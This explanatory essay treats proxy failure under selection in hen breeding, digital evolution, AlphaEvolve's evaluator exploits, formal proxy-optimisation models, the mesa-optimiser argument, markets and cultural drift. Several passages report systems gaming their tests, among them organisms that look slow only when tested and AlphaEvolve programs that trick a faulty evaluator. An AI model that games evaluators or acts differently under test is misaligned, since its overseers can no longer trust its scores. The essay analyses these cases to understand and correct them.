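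In John and colleagues' scheme, the farmer is the regulator, total egg production is the goal, the hens are the agents, and each hen's own egg count is the proxy. Pecking can raise a hen's own count without raising total production. The example has the same structure as the earlier one with cooperators and defectors, where selection lowered the population's mean fitness. It was unclear there whether anything had failed, but here the failure is clear because the farmer gets fewer eggs.

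A breeder can also impose conditions that natural populations seldom meet. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that group selection works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange members, and when survivors of a failed group don't mate in new groups. Most biologists think this combination is too rare in nature to explain much cooperation. Muir came close to it by caging sisters and half-sisters together and rejecting whole families.

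### Organisms that changed their behaviour during a test

In evolutionary computation, a programmer writes a scoring rule, and a computer uses it to score many variants of a design and makes new ones from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which the results surprised the researchers. In 1997, for example, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a mechanism that would stop aircraft quickly but safely on a carrier deck. Evolution produced designs that applied enough force to destroy a real aircraft. The number was too large for the computer to store, so it sometimes rolled over to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car, and the simulator registered no force.

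Another evolutionary algorithm played the Atari game Q\*bert and exploited a bug that raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over again and again. The algorithm achieved its objective, which was to maximise the score. It failed only if the aim was a program that played the game well as its designers intended, because the score was a bad proxy for that.

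Charles Ofria's case, also in the collection, involved the same kind of digital organisms as the experiment by Clune and colleagues. To study how they coped with high mutation rates, Ofria had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates should have stayed level, but they kept rising.

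The test environment supplied the same inputs every time. Organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. Ofria next gave the test random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to use the random inputs to determine whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test.

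Those odds are better than they sound, because the system tested an organism only when it mutated. Suppose a mutation lets its carriers multiply 1.5 times as fast as their rivals in each generation, and half of the mutants pass the test. The test halves their number once, but over ten generations the advantage multiplies their descendants by about 58 relative to their rivals, for a net gain of about 29-fold. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

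Two selection processes were operating. Ofria's test had a goal, to keep out faster copiers, and a proxy, speed in the test environment. That proxy failed badly. The organisms were also competing with one another in the main population, where faster copiers spread as they always do. No organism could spread there by only appearing to copy itself quickly, because only real copies added to its numbers.

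These cases are anecdotes that researchers remembered because they were surprising, so they say little about how often evolutionary searches go wrong.

### A score better than the best possible answer

Newer systems use a language model to produce the variants. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluator, a fixed piece of code that the user typically supplies, then runs and scores each new program, and the highest scorers become the basis for later programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluator as the fitness function and reports on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched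 it on 36, and fell short on the rest.

It also sometimes found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. Some arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at selected points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks only whole numbers, it will accept *x*² − *x*, which is never negative at a whole number but equals −0.25 at *x* = 0.5.

In one problem, the researchers could prove that the score was wrong. The aim was to link pairs of points in a network while forming as few triangles (three points all linked to one another) as possible. A large network can avoid triangles if no more than half of all pairs are linked, but above that share some are inevitable. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already worked out the minimum share of triples that form triangles for every share of linked pairs.

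Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks and plotted each as a point on a graph, with its share of linked pairs on the horizontal axis and its share of triangles on the vertical axis. They joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. AlphaEvolve soon got a smaller area than the area under Razborov's curve, which should have been impossible.

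The straight lines caused this. Razborov's curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between two points on it can run below it. When half of the pairs are linked, the minimum share of triangles is 0, and when two-thirds are linked, it is 22.2%. Halfway between these, a straight line gives 11.1%, but Razborov's formula gives 11.9%. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and the lines passed through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. When the researchers replaced the lines with bounds that cannot fall below the true curve, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct answer.

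The researchers asked AlphaEvolve only for lists of numbers and didn't tell it what the problem was, so it can hardly have intended to cheat. Hiding the problem did not protect the evaluator, although Haig saw an advantage in hidden criteria.

The researchers noticed the mistake because they knew the best possible score. On an unsolved problem, a faulty score could easily look like a discovery. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, mentions that pictures of the results helped reveal when an apparently perfect score came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

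Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Users typically could not describe their objective fully at the start and worked it out by experimenting. So a goal set by a person may be partly undefined, and a strange result may lead that person to revise it. Some results are still clear failures, such as programs that got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data that tricked the evaluator but were no use to anyone.

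### Giving up whatever the measure leaves out

The egg count left out what each hen did to her cage-mates. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when their model actually predicts harm.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that might matter, such as happiness or beauty. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. More of any feature is better, other things being equal, but every increase uses up limited resources. Each feature has a lowest possible level.

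Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, one could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

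Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be no more than 20. True value is *x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* alone. Starting from 3 of each, optimisation might go like this:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
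| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy can rise without reducing anything else, because some resources are unused. Once they run out, beauty has to fall, and each further gain in happiness reduces it by more. The last 0.25 units of happiness lower beauty by two units. The best state available has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64.

By the theorem, the omitted features end up at their minimum, but it doesn't follow that this is bad. For that step, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called *Compactness*. Roughly, it means that if one keeps trading some features for others, true value eventually falls below any given level. If this condition holds and the omitted features can fall far enough, optimising a proxy can do unlimited damage.

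Neth objects that they may not be able to. If the example starts from 2 of each, optimising the proxy raises true value from 4 to 4.25. Beauty can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. Compactness also rules out any scale of value that has a worst possible level, even though a proxy can clearly fail on such a scale.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable state always keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then can't lead to the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. *Actual Balance* is stronger, requiring that some omitted feature is above its minimum now and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. In that case, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. Both conditions hold when the example starts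 from 3 of each, but only Minimal Balance holds when it starts from 2.

These claims describe where optimisation ends up, but the model doesn't estimate how long it takes to get there. A breeder may stop long before then, or run out of heritable differences to select. The model also assumes that one can trade any feature for any other, which is often untrue of animals. It therefore identifies a danger in breeding hens but can't predict how many eggs a farmer will lose.

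Under the theorem, optimising one set of features will sacrifice the others when they compete for the same resources. This result doesn't depend on a true value, and it may apply loosely to natural selection, although selection doesn't reliably maximise any single quantity. Where a population's future or its members' comfort competes with leaving more descendants, selection will tend to reduce them, as happened with the bacteria whose cheaters destroyed their own populations. But calling the result a failure requires Minimal Balance or a similar condition, which makes sense only if there is a true value to compare with the proxy. A breeder's goal provides that value, whereas for selection in nature someone has to supply it from outside.

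### Evolution as an analogy for AI training

Researchers who worry about AI often cite natural selection as a process whose products come to pursue aims that differ from what the process selects for. Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training adjusts an AI system to earn a better score, but the resulting system may pursue an objective of its own, which may match the score only in the conditions of training. They call the training process the base optimiser and a system that pursues its own objective a mesa-optimiser. In their comparison, evolution is the base optimiser and humans are the mesa-optimisers.

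The usual evidence is contraception. On this account, evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts a person's effect on relatives' reproduction as well as their own. It did so by giving people desires, such as the desire for sex, but contraception lets them have sex without having children. An AI system might likewise do what its developers want during training and something quite different afterwards.

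As with addiction, an organism's cue fails here, not selection's own measure. If the desire for children is partly heritable and people who want them more leave more descendants, selection will favour that desire.

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, disputes the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two copies of a gene for paleness breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one copy and 8 of the 16 with none. The gene's share of the population rises from 60% to 67.5%. Relative to their starting numbers, it leaves about 1.4 times as many copies as the alternative version. That ratio is a difference in fitness, but it only measures how strongly the breeder selected for paleness, which was the actual target.

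Sotala argues that the same is true when birds do the selecting. In parts of industrial England, soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, so selection favoured dark colouring. When the air became cleaner, selection favoured pale colouring again. On this view, selection's targets change over time, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours each one.

A reader replied in the comments that a breeder's choice of colour is what makes that colour fit, whereas in nature a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. This also explains why the favoured colour changed with the soot. That seems right, and it is a good reason to treat survival and reproduction as more basic than colour. But it supports calling fitness selection's goal only in the weak sense that variants which reproduce better tend to spread. It doesn't give selection a further goal that a dark or pale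 moth could fail to meet.

Sotala also thinks that contraception is a poor example of humans abandoning what evolution selected them for. People limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have fewer than farmers, who can put them to work. People also want children for their own sake, and in one 2022 survey only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. So humans may still be acting on the mixture of desires that selection gave them, but in new circumstances. The commenter accepted much of this but pointed out that the same desires now produce fewer and fewer children.

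The two disagreed less than it first appeared. Sotala accepted the weaker claim that behaviour which served some end in one environment may stop serving it in another, but rejected the stronger claim that human evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to become unrecognisable. The weaker claim is enough to justify testing AI systems in new conditions, but the stronger one needs evidence from AI itself, since developers can keep the training objective fixed in a way that nature does not.

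Another response to the contraception example is to broaden the goal. Perhaps selection favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, whether or not it consists of genes. Humanity might then be doing extremely well, since it could survive for a very long time and spread far beyond the Earth. But the history of life fits many goals equally well, including more copies of DNA, more copies of anything that works like DNA, and persistence in general. If people replaced their DNA with a different molecule, they would fail completely by the first standard but could succeed by the others. Past births and deaths cannot settle which standard is correct, whereas one can at least ask an AI system's developers what they wanted.

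### The top position or the missing goal?

Pernu exempted selection from proxy failure because of its place in the hierarchy, as the most general controller and the basis of competition. But selection can escape proxy failure without being at the top. For example, selection among the genes in one body operates below selection among organisms. When a driver gets into 90% of an animal's sperm, that may harm the animal and the species, but selection among genes has not missed any goal of its own.

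A process can also fail when it is at the top, with nothing regulating it. Suppose the mathematicians had set AlphaEvolve to work on the triangle problem with the faulty evaluator and never come back. The search would go on rewarding impossible answers and would fail to do what they built it for. The mathematicians would have left it a goal, but they would no longer be its regulators, because a regulator rewards or selects something and they would be doing neither.

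A higher regulator can repair a failure. Ofria kept changing the test until it worked, and the mathematicians rewrote their evaluator. Neth similarly recommends stopping optimisation when true value begins to fall, then looking for a better proxy. This requires noticing the fall, which is hard if the effects are delayed or difficult to measure. A regulator at the top can still suffer proxy failure, and the failure is harder to correct because no higher regulator exists to attempt a repair.

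Pernu could reply that selection did not fail even in these cases. A farmer who breeds from aggressive hens has chosen a bad measure, and selection did what the measure rewarded, like Sober's toy when someone uses it to collect green balls. This description is fair, but it exempts selection in a henhouse or a computer from proxy failure just as much as selection in the wild. The exemption therefore can't depend on natural selection being the most general controller.

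## Do markets and cultures share the exemption?

Farmers and programmers who use selection usually know what they want from it. Markets and cultures are harder to classify. Firms compete for customers and norms compete for followers, and no central authority picks the winners, just as in nature. But people also make the rules of markets, live under the norms, and want something from both.

### Survival of the profitable

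Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profit maximisation, which economists often assume firms practise, is no guide to action when the future is uncertain. A plan with a higher average profit may also carry a greater risk of heavy losses, and a manager trying to maximise profits can't tell from that goal alone whether to prefer it to a safer plan. Firms stay in business by actually making money, whatever their managers intended, and those that keep losing it disappear.

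In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They chose it by luck, though an observer might praise their foresight. If the petrol then moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, although nobody has changed route.

Surviving firms only have to be better than their actual competitors, and some are just lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started. This is a reason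 for caution about economists' tendency, described by John and colleagues, to treat the survival of a business practice, such as paying fixed wages, as evidence that it is the best one available.

Milton Friedman and others used market selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, reviewed later work and found that the defence holds only under some conditions. It works in a model where prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and they grow by reinvesting their earnings. But if profits are partly random, the firms most likely to survive are not the ones that maximise expected profit. A firm run to maximise the value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, which a run of losses will eventually exhaust. Prices also change as firms grow, and this changes which firms are profitable. In some models,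 inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

### Which traders keep their money

A similar argument is that investors with accurate beliefs will take money from the rest until prices reflect the truth. This is correct in a *complete* market, where people can trade on every possible future event, if all traders are equally patient.

Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and repeatedly bet all of it on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows this and puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails. The other thinks the coin is fair and splits the money equally. Whatever odds the bets pay, each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 typical rounds the accurate trader is about 7.5 times as rich as the other, and after 500 typical rounds more than 23,000 times as rich.

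Patience matters because wealth grows only if its owner doesn't spend it. If the accurate trader spent 3% of their wealth every round and the other spent nothing, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's would shrink by about 1% a round, and the trader with the wrong beliefs would end up with nearly everything.

In an incomplete market, accurate traders can lose even if they are as patient as their rivals. In Blume and Easley's example, traders who are much too optimistic about an asset push up its price. The best response for accurate traders may be to consume more now and save less, but their share of the wealth then dwindles until they no longer affect prices.

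Market selection rewards accuracy and efficiency only when they help a trader or firm accumulate wealth, much as natural selection spreads cooperation only when cooperators leave more descendants. Finding the truth is a goal of the market only if somebody has made it one, though an economist who expected markets to find it may be disappointed.

### Profit as a proxy for welfare

People do give markets aims. The usual defence of competition is that it makes people better off, because customers pay only for what they find useful, so profit draws resources to where they do the most good. On this view, profit is a proxy for the goal of welfare.

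As John and colleagues recognise, the proxy cascade ties a firm's internal targets to profit but doesn't tie profit to welfare.

The standard example is harm to people outside the transaction. Suppose a factory can save £10 a tonne by switching to a process that does £15 of damage to its neighbours. The switch raises profit but lowers welfare by £5 a tonne, and factories that refuse to switch may go out of business. A tax of £15 a tonne on the damaging process, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, would make the cleaner process more profitable. It corrects the proxy by making the factory's profit reflect the damage.

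Profit can mislead even when the only people affected are the buyers. *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* (Sacco, 2024) argues that firms now sell highly addictive goods on an unprecedented scale by exploiting the dopamine system. If economists assume that every purchase makes the buyer better off, they count these sales as gains in welfare. One proxy failure then leads to another, because dopamine misleads the buyer, whose spending misleads anyone who judges the market by its profits. Sacco wants economists to replace the idea of people as pleasure-seekers with a biological account of how bodies regulate themselves, but doesn't explain how this would keep such goods off the market.

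If profit were the only purpose of a market, markets would share the exemption, because profit can't fail as a measure of profit. But few supporters of markets would accept that description. John and colleagues also point out that people construct almost all the rules of market selection. A government that taxes pollution is regulating the market from above, so a national market isn't a top-level process in the way natural selection might be. A global market comes closer, since no world government can tax its pollution.

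### When good intentions slow the drift

Many institutions besides markets use competition to serve some public purpose. Universities compete on publications and hospitals on patient numbers, for example. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, built a computer model of such systems. Each round has two phases:

1. The agents, which could be research groups or companies, take turns to adjust how hard they work. They care about beating the cutoff for survival, but also about the social goal itself.
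2. Agents whose proxy scores fall below the cutoff may be eliminated. Copies of winning agents replace them, with small random changes in their practices.

The model treats the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle between them. The cosine of the angle is the amount of good an agent does per unit of effort when it works purely for the proxy. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so each unit of effort produces half a unit of good. At 90° it produces none, and at 120° it does half a unit of harm.

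The geometry also shows why competition can harm the goal even when the proxy is fairly good. At 60°, a practice that points midway between the two directions scores about 0.87 on both. Turning it fully towards the proxy raises the proxy score to 1 but cuts the goal score to 0.5. An agent facing elimination has a strong reason to accept that trade, and selection favours agents that do.

Under selection alone, practices would come to serve only the proxy. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, found that agents' concern for the goal can stop this partway. Presumably they work harder at practices they believe in, which makes up for some of the proxy score they lose by serving the goal. The system then stays at an intermediate level of corruption. Braganza calls this *lock-in*, because competition prevents agents from serving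 the goal as well as they would like, even when they all know that the proxy is flawed. One of Braganza's examples is the persistence of journal impact factors, which many scientists dislike.

The model depends on large assumptions, including that the agents share a goal and know how their work affects it. Braganza argues that society must have some goal in mind if it maintains an artificial competition, but acknowledges that the stated goal may be only a public justification. Still, in the model, agents' concern for the goal can limit proxy failure without a higher regulator. For example, a scientist who cares about the truth may accept a slower career. Natural selection has no equivalent limit, because genes can't care about a goal and give up copies of themselves for it.

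### Norms that spread by persuasion

Culture can evolve by selection because norms and institutions differ, people pass them on by teaching and imitation, and some spread more than others. A society's way of life may spread because the society conquers or outgrows its neighbours, attracts migrants, or impresses outsiders enough that they copy it.

Selection among groups is often more plausible for culture than for genes. Migration quickly mixes the genes of neighbouring groups, but newcomers tend to adopt local norms, so the groups can stay culturally distinct. Punishment also reduces the advantage of cheating. If villagers shun anyone who hoards food, hoarders don't do better than their neighbours, and the sharing norm can last long enough to help the whole village. But punishment can preserve harmful norms just as well.

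Cultural learning can also go wrong without any conflict. Henrich (2004) argues that people probably evolved to learn from others because it gave them useful information, but that the same abilities can cause harmful changes or make a group lose technology. For example, if apprentices usually copy a master's work slightly badly, a group needs enough apprentices that one occasionally does better than the master. A small, isolated group may gradually lose the skill.

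A norm can also spread while reducing the number of children its followers have. Suppose that adults with a large-family norm raise 1.5 children each, and that a third of those children switch to a small-family norm when they grow up. Adults with the small-family norm raise only 0.8 children each, all of whom keep it. If 100 adults start with the first norm and 10 with the second, the large-family group stays at 100, because it loses 50 of its 150 children every generation. The small-family group grows to 58, then 96, then 127, and levels off at 250, about 70% of the population, even though its members never have enough children to replace themselves.

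Here, selection among norms favours small families, while selection among genes favours any heritable tendency to resist the switch to them. Braganza cites low birth rates across modern societies as a sign that culture is undermining genetic fitness. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal, as it did with the driver genes that spread at their carriers' expense. Most people don't choose their family size in order to spread their genes, so it would be odd to call a small family a failure on their part.

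### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks low birth rates are a symptom of a larger problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave in 2024. He claimed that evolution between species does more for adaptation than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the last couple of centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and most change now happens inside the few that remain. Famine and war, which used to remove failing cultures, have become rarer. So cultures keep changing, but selection no longer removes the harmful changes.

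Hanson mainly worries about features that are hard to vary within a culture, such as shared ideas about family or status. A company can try a new production method while its rivals keep the old one, so competition can still select the better one. But if everyone in a culture shares a norm, people can see its harm only by comparing that culture with others.

Hanson's starting point is doubtful as biology. Selection among species is slow and usually weak, and it could not stop the drivers or cheaters from spreading. The claim is more plausible for cultures, since conformity within groups keeps them different from one another.

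The point about numbers is stronger, because when there are few cultures, luck affects which norms spread nearly as much as merit does. Suppose that whenever a culture dies out, a copy of another replaces it, and that a harmful norm makes its culture 10% less likely to be copied. If the norm starts in one of ten cultures, it has about a 6% chance of eventually spreading to all ten, compared with 10% for a harmless norm. If it starts in one of 100 cultures, its chance of spreading to all of them is only about three in a million.

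In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson expects that if groups with high birth rates kept doubling and replaced today's dominant culture, as Christians took over the Roman Empire, they too would become rich and peaceful, merge into new monocultures, and start to drift again. To people who don't mind if their culture is maladaptive, he replies that a lineage has to exist to achieve anything. This is a fair point, but it matters only to people who want something that depends on their lineage lasting.

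Some critics of Hanson think that "drift" is just a new name for evolutionary mismatch, and that birth rates fell because living conditions changed. They may be right about the cause, but weak selection would still make the problem harder to correct. Others object that low fertility is the only clearly harmful trend Hanson has identified, and that it is recent, since birth rates in many rich countries rose in the middle of the 20th century. Hanson's theory predicts many harmful changes, so more examples would strengthen it considerably.

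Another objection is that people may be abandoning old norms for good reasons, especially norms that mattered only when life was more dangerous. People can find bad norms without selection among cultures, by arguing, looking at the evidence and changing their minds. Critics also doubt that selection among civilisations has worked well for thousands of years, given how few there have been. If they are right, much of what people value in modern culture came from something other than such selection.

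The forecast about fast-growing groups is especially fragile because small changes in birth rates, or in how many children leave the group, can greatly change the result. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every 20 years would number about 13 billion after three centuries, but only about 72 million if it doubled every 40 years.

If Hanson is right, there is too little selection to weed out harmful norms, as when drift carries a small population of animals away from its optimum. That would not be proxy failure, because no measure would have been gamed.

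### Selection without anything to value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about the opposite case, in which selection remains strong. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, he argued that people can't assume evolution will keep producing beings with lives worth living. Consciousness, play, humour and love may have helped our ancestors reproduce, but future conditions could make them a waste of resources.

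In one of Bostrom's scenarios, minds that run on computers can replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules. If every replacement brings an economic advantage, competition might eventually produce a sophisticated society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, minds remain conscious but give up everything except work. People today may use wit or music partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake, but minds that could inspect one another directly would not need such displays.

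Even a small reproductive disadvantage would be enough. If beings who spend no time on play multiply 1% faster each year than those who do, they will outnumber them by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 years, assuming that both groups began in equal numbers and had room to grow. Bostrom's argument holds even if selection works properly, because it requires only that what people value differs from what reproduces fastest, which already happens in nature.

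Bostrom proposes a *singleton* as the remedy, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It might be a world government, a dominant AI, or a moral code that everyone effectively enforces. It could change the terms of competition, for example by taxing beings that had given up what people value and subsidising the rest. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve.

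Such a power would have goals, so it could suffer proxy failure. If it subsidised conscious beings, for example, it would need a test for consciousness and would give resources to those that passed. Beings that could pass using few resources would then multiply, whether or not they were conscious. Similarly, Ofria's digital organisms evolved to look slow during a test and copy themselves quickly afterwards.

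A singleton would also lack the safeguard of competition, through which a firm with bad measures may lose out to a rival with better ones. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be most persistent and far-reaching where regulators face few constraints. A singleton could revise its own tests, as Ofria did, and the people under it might care enough about the goal to report problems, as in Braganza's model. But it would first have to notice that a test was failing, and it would probably rely on other proxies to do so.

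### The case for keeping things separate

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, recommend almost the opposite of a singleton, arguing that many different proxies do less harm than one that everybody optimises. A brain, for example, has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, each a rough proxy for fitness. Together they work reasonably well, but addiction occurs when one goal takes over.

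They think the parts of a system need time apart for diversity to last. They cite research in which groups solved problems better when members first worked alone and then combined their solutions, and research in which too much communication made groups less diverse and less successful. They also describe a population of game-playing programs that has settled on always playing "rock" in rock-paper-scissors. A mutant that plays "paper" will take over, then one that plays "scissors", and the population can keep cycling through the three moves without improving. In a more varied population, members have to find new strategies.

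Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend this to whole civilisations. Intelligent species tend to connect everyone on their planet, so that information spreads immediately and differences disappear. A mistake could then affect everyone at once. The researchers suggest this might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other intelligent life. They advise against concentrating intelligence in one place, and want AI systems to have different objectives and ways of working.

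The explanation of the Fermi paradox is very speculative. Intelligent life may simply be rare or too far away, and experiments on small groups are weak evidence about why a civilisation would collapse. The more modest argument is better. If several societies try different things, one can fail while the others survive and learn from its failure. Lineage selection also depends on such separate trials.

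In their reply, John and colleagues agree that diversity can reduce or delay proxy failure, but they don't think it removes the risk. If a regulator ranks its options consistently, its many proxies still amount to a single score, which agents can learn to raise. Real diversity may require some inconsistency within a system, with different parts pursuing goals that sometimes conflict.

A singleton could allow this by letting regions choose their own goals and measures. But if one region could grow faster by giving up what the others valued, the singleton would have to intervene or let that region spread. To intervene, it would need a common measure of what was worth protecting, and every region would then have a reason to score well on that measure.
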